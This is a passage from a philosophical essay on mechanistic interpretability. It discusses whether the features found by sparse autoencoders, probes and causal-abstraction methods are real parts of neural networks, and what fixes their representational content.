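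Directions have an advantage over clusters when several things are true of an input at once. In the earlier example of sixteen coloured shapes, a cluster account needs a cluster for each, and the cluster for green squares has no part that stands for green. Eight directions are enough, because the same "green" direction contributes to the patterns for green squares and green circles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that the philosophical work on clusters and regions in many ways anticipated current debates about the linear hypothesis.

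With enough directions, one can write any pattern as such a sum, so the formula alone has little content. The hypothesis has empirical content only if it includes the claims that the same directions serve for many inputs, that a few of them are enough for any one input, that each corresponds to a definite property, and that later layers respond to them. Researchers distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent many features this way, from a strong version, that they represent all features this way.

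### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An experimenter can record h but knows neither the directions nor the strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to find both. It has two parts. The encoder takes a recorded pattern and estimates a strength for each of n features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, cᵢ is a bias, and ReLU is again the threshold at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the pattern from these strengths:

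ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The set of directions d₁ to dₙ is called the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases of both parts, over millions of recorded patterns, to make the following quantity small:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt pattern is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active features. The experimenter chooses λ to set the balance between the two. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

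The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. With A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), the pattern (1, 0) equals A alone, but it also equals 2A + B + C. Both reconstruct the pattern perfectly. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the first.

The penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose that A and B often occur together at strength 1, which gives the pattern (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with a fourth direction, D = (0.5, 0.87), could represent this pattern with a total strength of 1, while using A and B takes a total strength of 2. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by adding an entry for "A with B", even if the network always uses the two features separately.

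### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary entry may track a property perfectly without playing any role in the network's answers. An experimenter can test whether it plays a role by changing its strength and checking whether the answers change. In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it correctly completed with "Austin". The prompt does not mention Texas, so they investigated whether the model represented Texas on the way to its answer or had simply learned to connect Dallas and "capital" with Austin.

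They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a dictionary for predicting the outputs of the model's feed-forward modules from their inputs. Several features active on this prompt also respond to Texas in many other texts, and the researchers grouped these by hand. When they turned down the Texas group and turned on the California features recorded from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia made it answer "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire made it answer "Constantinople", although features for places other than American states had to be turned up more strongly.

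These swaps are good evidence of an intermediate step. If the model only associated Dallas directly with Austin, we would have no reason to expect features from a prompt about Oakland to make it produce the capital of California. The same analysis also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the one through Texas, so the model seems to have two routes to the same answer, and an experimenter can change one of them separately.

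But the part in this example is a group of features spread over several layers, and people grouped them because they looked related. The experiment supports the claim that something in the network stands for Texas, or at least has some of the effects that a representation of Texas would have. It doesn't show that each feature is itself a part.

### Dictionaries that disagree

The features a sparse autoencoder finds can depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 hidden units in the feed-forward module of a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger one had three, which responded to letters in such strings, to digits in them, and to strings that encode ordinary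 text. The researchers called this feature splitting. If sparse autoencoders uncovered a fixed set of parts, the larger dictionary should have found the same features as the smaller one, plus others it had missed.

Splitting need not be a problem. A person can correctly classify the same animal as a dog and as a poodle. But Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled basis for choosing one level of detail over another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask and colleagues in 2025, adds that finer features are not always more basic. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a first autoencoder's dictionary. A feature for Einstein was roughly a sum of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary may therefore contain entries for frequent combinations, as in the example of A with B.

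Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also from 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs for dictionaries of about 131,000 features on a feed-forward module of Llama 3 8B. The older type of autoencoder, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable across runs than the type that keeps the k largest strengths. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

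This is a more serious difficulty than splitting, because the network is the same in both runs. It might still have a fixed set of features, with each run finding a different sample of them. That would explain why the two dictionaries overlap only in part, but it would also mean that we cannot learn the complete set from a single run.

### Features that are not single directions

Each feature in a dictionary has one direction and one strength, but some properties don't fit this form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first released in 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need several dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if it does not break down into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together.

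They found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months of the year. In an idealised version, day number k lies at the angle 360k/7 degrees, so its position is

(cos(360k/7), sin(360k/7))

Moving two days forward is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Sunday to Tuesday. Either coordinate alone is ambiguous. For example, the cosine is the same for the day after day 0 and the day before it. Engels and colleagues asked the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. By changing the position on the circle inside the model, they could change its answer to match. The vehicle here is a point on a circle in a plane, and the plane as a whole represents the day of the week.

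A standard dictionary can represent this circle by giving each day its own direction. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping dictionary features that point in similar directions. The seven entries describe the patterns accurately but omit the order of the days, which the model uses in its calculations. Such circles are compatible with a looser version of the linear hypothesis, in which a feature can be a subspace with several dimensions.

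Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a code that does not fit even the looser version. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), they trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The smallest networks stored the symbol for each position at a different order of magnitude, rather than in a separate direction or subspace.

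For example, a single unit could store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the activation 0.372. The digits share one dimension, so multiplying the activation by a weight changes them all together. To read the second digit, one must first identify the 3 and subtract 0.3. Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onion" representations because one must peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. To show that the networks used this code, they changed the symbol at a chosen position. In the smallest networks, this worked when the change took the scale of that position into account, but not when they looked for a separate subspace.

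The result refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, since these networks have definite parts, one for each position in the sequence, that are not directions. But it is weak evidence about how common such codes are. The larger recurrent networks in the same study used separate subspaces, so networks may use the onion code when they have too few units for separate subspaces. No comparable result shows that large language models rely on it.

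### Found in the network or imposed by the method?

Those who think researchers discover these parts can point to the interventions. An experimenter chooses the dictionary size and the penalty, but those choices don't make a model output "Sacramento" when someone swaps one group of features for another. The model's later layers must already respond to those directions in the right way. NETtalk's vowels and consonants also separated in networks with different weights, output codes and training words, which would be a strange coincidence if the clustering procedure alone had produced the division.

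Those who think the method imposes the parts can point to the disagreements between dictionaries. They can also argue that interpretable features may reflect the texts more than the network, as the spelling of vowels did in Rosenberg's analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. The features scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing about language, so an interpretable feature is not enough to show what a network learned in training.

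Agreement between different networks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some researchers have argued that large models converge on the same internal representations as they grow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that larger models are more likely to appear similar by chance. After Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained. Landau and Keren add that even real agreement would not settle what the shared patterns represent, because an internal state can correlate with many things at once.

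Williams and colleagues reject the assumption behind the dispute, that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain an animal by its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and no level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) supports this view with a formal result. One can redescribe a system with different variables and get a second causal model as accurate as the first, provided that one also changes which operations count as basic interventions.

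Several decompositions can be acceptable without being equally good. An organ and its cells are both real parts of an animal because the cells make up the organ. Similarly, one broad base64 feature and three narrow ones can both correctly describe the same network. Two dictionaries would be harder to reconcile if their features overlapped but neither set subdivided the other, and researchers' differing interests wouldn't explain a mismatch that came only from random starting weights. Researchers would need to test which dictionary better predicts the effects of new interventions. If neither does, there may be no fact about which features are the network's own.

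The evidence up to 2026 that a proposed part belongs to the network itself is therefore much stronger for some proposals than for others. It is good for the circle of weekdays and the group of Texas features, because changing them altered the model's answers as their supposed content predicts. It is weaker for the vowel and consonant clusters, which recur across networks but which Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not manipulate. It is weakest for a feature that appears in one dictionary of 131,000 features but not in the next, if the only evidence for it is that people can name it.

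## Does a part have a content of its own, or only the network as a whole?

Suppose a network takes input from a garden camera and opens a flap to let dogs in. One of its hidden units is on whenever a dog is in view. The unit stays off for foxes in daylight but turns on for them at dusk, and the flap opens. Most people would say that the unit represents dogs and that the network mistakes foxes for dogs in poor light. But one could also say that the unit represents "dog or fox at dusk", in which case the network has made no mistake. Or the unit might represent a dog-like outline, or only a certain arrangement of light and dark in the image.

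This is the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren trace to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1987 work. If a state represents whatever causes it, every apparent error adds to the list of things it represents, and the state can never be wrong. Better methods for isolating parts don't help, because the experimenter has already isolated this unit. Something else must determine which candidate is correct, and theories of content differ on what that is.

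### What could make the unit mean "dog"?

Perhaps the unit represents whatever it carries most information about. Suppose 1,000 camera images show 500 dogs, 400 cats and 100 foxes, with 50 of the foxes appearing at dusk. The unit is on for all the dogs and for those 50 foxes. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit's state shares 0.99 bits with "dog or fox at dusk" and only 0.76 with "dog", so on this account the unit represents the disjunction. If we allow only "dog", "cat" and "fox" as candidates, "dog" has the highest value, but "cat" is close behind at 0.74 bits because the unit is off for every cat. And we, rather than the theory, have then ruled out the disjunction by choosing which candidates to allow.

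Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of texture, and information alone gives no reason to pick one of these as the cell's content. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland used a similar notion, "calibrational" content, which Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, explains with a thermometer. A certain height of red alcohol has the content "0°C" because it reliably indicates that temperature. An account of this kind is easy to apply to a trained network because it requires only a record of the unit's responses to a representative sample of inputs, but it can't explain why responding to the fox is a mistake.

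Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, tie a state's content to its function. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept its owner's ancestors alive. Training could give parts of a network functions in a similar way. If the weights leading into the unit changed as they did because responding to dogs reduced the error, the unit's function is to respond to dogs, and it malfunctions when it responds to a fox at dusk. Establishing this would require the training data and some way to trace how they shaped the weights.

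Even a complete training record might not settle the content. If all the training images were taken in the daytime, "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk" would fit every example equally well. The trainers' intentions may not settle it either, since the trainers of the tank detector wanted it to find tanks, but their training rewarded a response to the light.

Historical accounts of content also face a more general worry. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp accidentally creating Swampman, an exact copy of a person. The equivalent here is a network whose weights come from a random number generator and happen to match those of the trained network. This copy would open the flap for the same animals, but on a strictly historical account none of its units would represent anything. According to Landau and Keren, Shea later accepted that Swampman has no settled contents at first,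 and held that he acquires them as he learns from feedback. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn, so its states could acquire content in a similar way only if something else stabilised its success, such as an owner who keeps it because it works.

Other philosophers compare representations to maps, in which the relations among marks correspond to the relations among places. A single unit has too little structure for this, so the comparison has to be with patterns over a whole layer. If the patterns for dogs, wolves, foxes and cats lie at distances that match how similar the animals are, a pattern could represent dogs because of its place among the others. The account allows for error, because a fox seen at dusk could produce the dog pattern and so be put in the wrong place on the map. The account requires an independent measure of how similar the animals are, and evidence that later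 layers respond to the relations among the patterns.

But correspondence can also leave content undetermined. In the idealised circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues described, there are 14 ways to match the seven equally spaced points to the days while preserving all the distances, because the week can start at any point and run in either direction. The distances alone therefore do not determine which point represents Monday.

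On the last of the four accounts, the unit's content depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Two networks could have identical dog units, which respond to exactly the same images. In one, the unit simply opens the flap. In the other, a later unit also receives a signal for bushy tails and keeps the flap shut when both signals are on. The dog unit in this second network seems to represent "dog-shaped animal", because the flap can stay shut even when the unit is active. To apply this account, an experimenter has to trace the unit's effects as well as its causes. But in the first network, the flap opens for dogs and for foxes at dusk, and the wiring does not determine which of these openings is a success. That requires a standard of success, which theories based on function try to provide. I think combining this account with those theories is more promising than using either alone.

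If a unit's content depends on its role in the network, it depends on what other units do with its output, and the content of those units depends in turn on others. This leads towards semantic holism, the view that the content of each state in a system depends on the contents of all the others.

### Coffee with and without the cup

According to Smolensky, a network's states represent the environment correctly to the extent that the whole system meets its goals. He also gave an example of how a part depends on its surroundings, which he credited to a suggestion by Zenon Pylyshyn in a 1984 debate. In this example, a network's representation of coffee is what remains after subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee.

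If the units stand for fairly simple features, the pattern for a cup with coffee includes an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup removes the container and leaves coffee as it occurs in a cup, with the shape of the cup's inside and in contact with its porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would give a different result, perhaps a brown powder touching metal, and a tree with coffee or a man with coffee would give others. Smolensky concluded that there are many coffee patterns, which share a family resemblance. Because these patterns overlap, the network processes them in similar ways, much as a classical machine would process identical symbols.

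The example shows that the vehicle changes with its context. The content may still stay the same, because different patterns can represent the same thing, just as a word keeps its meaning in different handwriting. Smolensky does make the stronger claim that the remainder represents coffee in the context of a cup. The content of the coffee pattern may depend on context in this way, but the subtraction only makes sense if the units for "hot liquid" and "burnt odour" stand for the same features whether or not a cup is present. Smolensky says that he chose these features for simplicity and that a realistic network would use finer ones. Finer features would make the assumption harder to notice, but the subtraction would still depend on it.

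### Can two networks have the same content?

Paul Churchland went further and identified content with position in activation space, so two states have similar contents if their patterns lie close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that this view has some support from psychology. For example, it explains why people recognise a word faster after seeing one with a related meaning.

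In 1992 Fodor and Ernest Lepore named the view "state-space semantics" and raised an objection. If a content is a position in a space, two people can share it only if they share the space. The dimensions of that space must then have the same meanings for both people. But whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the sort of question the theory was meant to answer. The problem is especially clear with networks, because two of them may have different weights and different numbers of units. If their spaces have nothing in common, no state of one has the same content as any state of the other.

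Laakso and Cottrell replied that one can compare the distances between patterns and ignore the dimensions. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and coded the inputs in four ways to imitate species with different sense organs. The "real" code gave the intensity of the light at twelve wavelengths. The "binary" code represented the same twelve numbers as 96 zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" code represented each number as a bump of activity over five units. The "sequential" code omitted the light intensities and gave only the sample's number in a list grouped by colour.

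They trained five networks on each code, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. For each network, they recorded the hidden pattern for each of the 627 samples and calculated the distance between every pair of patterns, 196,251 distances in all. They measured the similarity of two networks as the correlation between their lists of distances. Rotating, reflecting or evenly stretching one network's hidden-unit space doesn't change this correlation.

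Networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and gaussian codes were above 0.8, even though the binary inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the real and gaussian inputs. Correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a fuller version of the real code and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes trained on the same code had an average correlation of 0.93. Their hidden patterns correlated much less with their own inputs (0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one), so the networks had not merely copied the geometry of their inputs. The correlation between networks trained on different codes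 was only about 0.3.

Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason for this low figure. They may be right, but the figure comes from the comparison closest to Fodor and Lepore's challenge, in which two systems sort the world in the same way through very different senses. The experiments show that networks of different sizes can share a geometry, but that networks trained on the same task don't necessarily share one.

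### Is a similar geometry a similar content?

Churchland called this work "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). The dimensions in the experiment are the activations of hidden units, whereas the dimensions in Churchland's theory of content are properties, such as redness or the width of a nose. One would need a further argument to show that matching the physical states of two networks also matches their contents.

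Fodor and Lepore also asked where the dimensions get their meanings. If a concept's content is its position along a dimension such as redness, the dimension can't get its content from the concept. Churchland seemed to accept that causal relations to red things fix the meaning of "red". They asked why causal relations to dogs shouldn't then fix the meaning of "dog" without any need for positions along dimensions.

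The earlier example of the small network that judges sentences about animals supports them. If the codes stand for dogs in one copy of the network and for wolves in another, the copies differ in content even though all their distances match, with a correlation of 1. Matching distances are therefore not sufficient for shared content. The colour experiment avoids this problem because Laakso and Cottrell labelled each pattern with the sample that had produced it, so they relied on causal relations as well as geometry. Their method does resolve the more limited worry that networks with different dimensions cannot be compared.

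Fodor and Lepore had a separate complaint about replacing sameness of content with similarity. Someone who wants a diamond will not settle for an imitation, however similar the two may be, so an explanation of what she buys has to distinguish them. Similarity also weakens along a chain. If networks X and Y have a correlation r, and so do Y and Z, the correlation between X and Z can be as low as

2r² − 1

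For r = 0.8 this is only 0.28, so we cannot sort networks into groups with the same content just by requiring a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. But this is no reason to give up on similarity altogether. The diamond example shows that similarity must be in a relevant respect, and for some purposes a loose match is enough. For example, two people can both avoid dogs even if only one of them thinks that dogs are related to wolves.

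Researchers now compare networks in many more ways. *Mind over metrics*, an article in The Transmitter, describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods", with no settled view of what it means for two systems to be alike. One widely used method, representational similarity analysis, compares brains with one another and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it has produced contradictory findings, possibly because researchers draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from it.

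In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models converge on the same representations. They reported growing agreement even between models for different kinds of data, and suggested that the models were approaching a representation of the one reality behind the data. Landau and Keren object that even if the agreement is real, it can't solve the disjunction problem. Two models might both group foxes at dusk with dogs. We couldn't tell from their agreement, however close, whether both represent dogs and make the same mistake, or both represent "dog or fox at dusk".

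### Depending on the whole is not the same as having no content

Even if the content of the dog unit depends on the entire network, as holism claims, the unit could still have determinate content of its own. Whether a chess piece is pinned depends on where the other pieces stand, but in any given position the piece is either pinned or not. Similarly, a network's particular weights, training history and surroundings may together make the unit represent dogs and nothing else. Holism makes it hard to see how two networks could share this content, or how it could survive further training, but these serious problems do not show that the unit has no content.

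"Holistic" has another sense in this debate. When Ramsey and colleagues called their network holistic, they were describing how it stored propositions. A network could store each proposition in a separate place and still have holistic meanings, if each proposition's meaning depended on its connections with the rest.

Clark shows how parts and wholes might have different kinds of content. He thinks beliefs, such as the belief that an object is a mine, may belong only to a whole organism with a wide range of skills. Each of its many inner networks would deal with a narrow aspect of the input, often one that everyday language has no word for. So nothing inside the organism would have the content "this is a mine", but the parts would still have the kind of content a thermometer has.

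One argument does try to show that a part has no content of its own because it depends on the rest of the network. It assumes that a part with its own content must be able to be wrong on its own. Smolensky held that when a network fails to meet its goals, one cannot in general trace the failure to a particular state. If that were true of every failure, no part could be wrong by itself. But he said only "in general", and he also considered solving the problem of assigning blame a central achievement of learning procedures. In the garden network, an experimenter could switch the dog unit off when a fox appears at dusk. If the flap then stayed shut and everything else worked normally, it would be reasonable to attribute the failure to that unit. Other failures may not be traceable to a single part, so each case has to be judged separately.

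### Do hidden units do more than pass on causes?

To show that parts have no content at all, one needs an argument that does not rest on holism. William Ramsey, who co-wrote the 1990 argument about beliefs, gave one in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He thought that anyone who calls an inner state a representation should be able to explain how it serves as one within the system. It is not enough that certain things reliably cause the state and that it causes something else. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey argued that many hidden units are like this. They respond to certain inputs and pass on the effect, and calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation.

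Some of this disagreement is about what "representation" means. Baker and colleagues point out that computer scientists commonly count any internal state that carries information about an input as a representation of it. In that sense hidden units are obviously representations, but so is a person's heart rate, which carries information about excitement. Ramsey's doubt is about the more demanding sense that philosophers and cognitive scientists usually have in mind.

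Appealing to function alone does not answer Ramsey. A firing pin has a function too, but when a dropped gun goes off, we say the pin malfunctioned, not that it misrepresented the trigger as pulled. Shea's argument from generalisation is a better reply. To explain why a network responds correctly to a new photograph, we may have to mention that the photograph shows a dog, like those the network was trained on. We can explain the firing pin's movements completely by the forces on it. Ramsey could answer that the unit responds to dogs, and that this explains the network's success without assuming that the unit represents them. I think this answer works for the garden network in which the unit only opens the flap.

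The relay description works less well for parts whose relations to one another matter. Ramsey himself accepted that an inner state represents if it belongs to a structure that the system uses as a model or map. The circle of weekdays looks like such a structure. Calling the model's position on it a mere relay would not explain why moving that position by a given angle changes the answer by a corresponding number of days.

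## What would show that a part of a network carries a particular content?

When Engels and colleagues changed a model's position on the circle of weekdays, they could change its answer to match. Such an experiment is better evidence of content than a correlation, but we still need to say what it has to establish. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a part of a network represents a property in a given task:

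- Information: the part carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the part could represent the property wrongly.

### Decoding a property from activations

Researchers test for information with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained on games of Othello. A probe can predict the state of the board from the network's activations, so they carry information about the board, much as smoke carries information about fire.

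A successful probe shows less than one might think. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. Let x be a sentence, h the activation pattern it produces, and P a property such as whether the subject is plural. Since the network computes h from x alone,

I(P; h) ≤ I(P; x)

and the two sides are equal if one can recover x from h. Under this mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence itself. The network's processing can only make that information easier to extract.

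A probe also can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose someone adds a copy of the dog unit to the garden network and sets all the copy's outgoing weights to zero. A probe could detect dogs equally well from either unit, but the copy would have no effect on the flap.

To test whether a network uses information, an experimenter has to change that information and observe the output. One method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe for a property, removes from the activations the direction the probe relies on, and repeats until new probes fail. If the network then performs worse, it was apparently using the property. But Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that this method fails to distinguish the content the experimenter has in mind from a confounding one. For example, if most sentences with plural subjects in the test set are also long, erasing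 whatever predicts a plural subject will also erase much of what predicts length. Either loss could explain the worse performance.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has a criterion of use similar to Harding's. If a model's behaviour gets worse as its representation becomes less accurate, the paper counts that as evidence that the model uses the representation. But nobody knows the overall algorithm a language model follows, so it is unclear what effect a given representation should have. One solution is to propose an algorithm first and test whether the network behaves as the algorithm predicts.

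### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for two identical diamonds followed by two identical faces, and also for two different shapes followed by two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons and other primates have not. Some researchers have argued that it requires a symbolic architecture.

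A natural algorithm compares the first pair and stores the result in a variable B₁, compares the second pair and stores the result in B₂, and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small network with hand-picked weights that does the same task. Its four inputs, x₁ to x₄, are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units, two for each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

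h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the absolute difference within the first pair, which we can call a. Similarly, h₃ + h₄ is the absolute difference b within the second pair. A second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means "same relation" and anything above zero means "different relation". The minus sign is essential because if the network added the last term instead, two differing pairs would give 1.98, which would wrongly mean "different relation".

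| Input | First hidden layer | a and b | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | same relation |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.01 | different relation |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | same relation |

### Swapping part of one state for part of another

If h₁ and h₂ together carry the result of the first comparison, changing that result should have the effect the algorithm predicts. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on one input, the base, while replacing part of its state with the values that part has on another input, the source.

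When the base input is (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so the output is 0. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values for the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first pair differs, makes the hidden layer (1, 0, 0, 0) and raises the output to 0.01. The algorithm predicts this change, because setting B₁ to "different" while B₂ remains "same" makes the two results unequal.

Neither h₁ nor h₂ alone can carry the result of comparing the first pair. Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the source input is (0, 1, 0, 0). The first pair differs in both inputs, so replacing the base's result with the source's should leave the network's answer unchanged. The answer does stay the same if the experimenter replaces the values of both units. If she replaces only h₁, its value falls from 1 to 0 while h₂ stays at 0, and the network gives the answer for a matching first pair, which neither input has.

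The sixteen possible inputs allow 256 combinations of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together gives the predicted output in all 256 cases. Swapping h₁ alone does so in 176 cases (69%), and swapping nothing would do so in 128 (50%). So the smallest part that carries the result of the first comparison is the pair of units, even though each unit has a regular response.

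Causal abstraction generalises this test. Let N be a network, A an algorithm and i an intervention on the network. We need a function τ that translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and a function ω that translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

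Here Run gives the values of all variables after the system computes its answer with the intervention in place. In the example, τ maps equal values of h₁ and h₂ to B₁ being "same", and an output of zero to "same relation". The algorithm has nothing that corresponds to the second hidden layer, which is allowed because an abstraction may leave out detail.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) why an extra condition like this is necessary. We can know every activation and weight in a network and still not understand it, and we can often easily think of a simple algorithm that would do the same task. The condition helps distinguish an algorithm that describes the network from one that is only plausible. They also show that many earlier methods, including causal tracing and sparse autoencoders, fit into the causal abstraction framework.

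Few trained networks match a simple algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% accuracy as exact abstraction and says that, in practice, research on large models aims only for an approximate match.

### Alignment maps and the search for them

In a trained network, the results of the two comparisons may be spread over the same units. Suppose that two units hold

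u = 0.71(a + b) and v = 0.71(a − b)

Suppose the base has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives the pattern (0.71, −0.71), and the source has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (0.71, 0.71). Swapping u changes nothing, because it is 0.71 in both. Swapping v changes both a and b, so no choice of units to swap changes a alone.

To change only a, an experimenter computes new coordinates from the units, 0.71(u + v) and 0.71(u − v), which equal a and b apart from rounding. She then replaces the first coordinate with the source's value and converts back to u and v. The result is the pattern (1.41, 0), which has a = 1 and b = 1, as intended.

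The function that computes the new coordinates is called an alignment map, usually written φ. It must be reversible so that the experimenter can convert back to ordinary activations after the swap. Each variable of the algorithm gets some of the new coordinates, and the rest may go unused.

Distributed alignment search finds such a map by training. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates each variable gets. The procedure then performs many swaps and adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions. Finally, the experimenter measures interchange intervention accuracy on swaps held out from training.

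Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Geiger and colleagues applied this method to a network that had learned the sameness task by backpropagation. They could not align the three-step algorithm with groups of units directly, but they found it by rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. This is good evidence that a network with distributed representations can have parts that carry "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same". The evidence is weaker than for the hand-built network, because the experimenter chooses both the algorithm and, through training, the map between it and the network.

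### When is the part wrong?

An experimenter can easily make a part of the hand-built network misrepresent. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both pairs of values match. Setting h₃ to 1 puts the second pair of units in a state that normally means "different", and the network wrongly outputs 0.01. The experimenter can locate the error because the algorithm specifies what B₂ should have been.

Errors that occur without interference are harder to classify. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the three-step algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A second algorithm, identical except for an exception covering that input, fits the network perfectly. The disjunction problem therefore recurs as a choice between algorithms. It would be natural to say that the network misrepresents the objects, but it could instead be following the second algorithm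 correctly.

They suggest two reasons for preferring the algorithm without the exception. The first is that it is simpler, so it may better predict what the network will do with other inputs. The second is that a larger system containing the network may treat the network's answer in the exceptional case as an error and tend to correct it. The second reason gives a standard of correctness, but that standard depends on facts about the larger system that no intervention inside the network could reveal.

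Some philosophers would drop the criterion of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it is unnecessary, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls it redundant for its own purposes. The criterion adds little to an experiment, since any part that carries imperfect information and affects the output will sometimes make the output wrong. But counting those cases as misrepresentation by the part requires a correct value from which it has departed, and the other two criteria do not supply one.

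*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task. It accepts this restriction for her purposes but says that a general account of representation should avoid it. In the sameness network, for example, units h₃ and h₄ represent sameness of facial expression only in a task where the inputs stand for faces. Similarly, the codes in the sentence network could just as well have meant wolves as dogs.

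### A map for every algorithm

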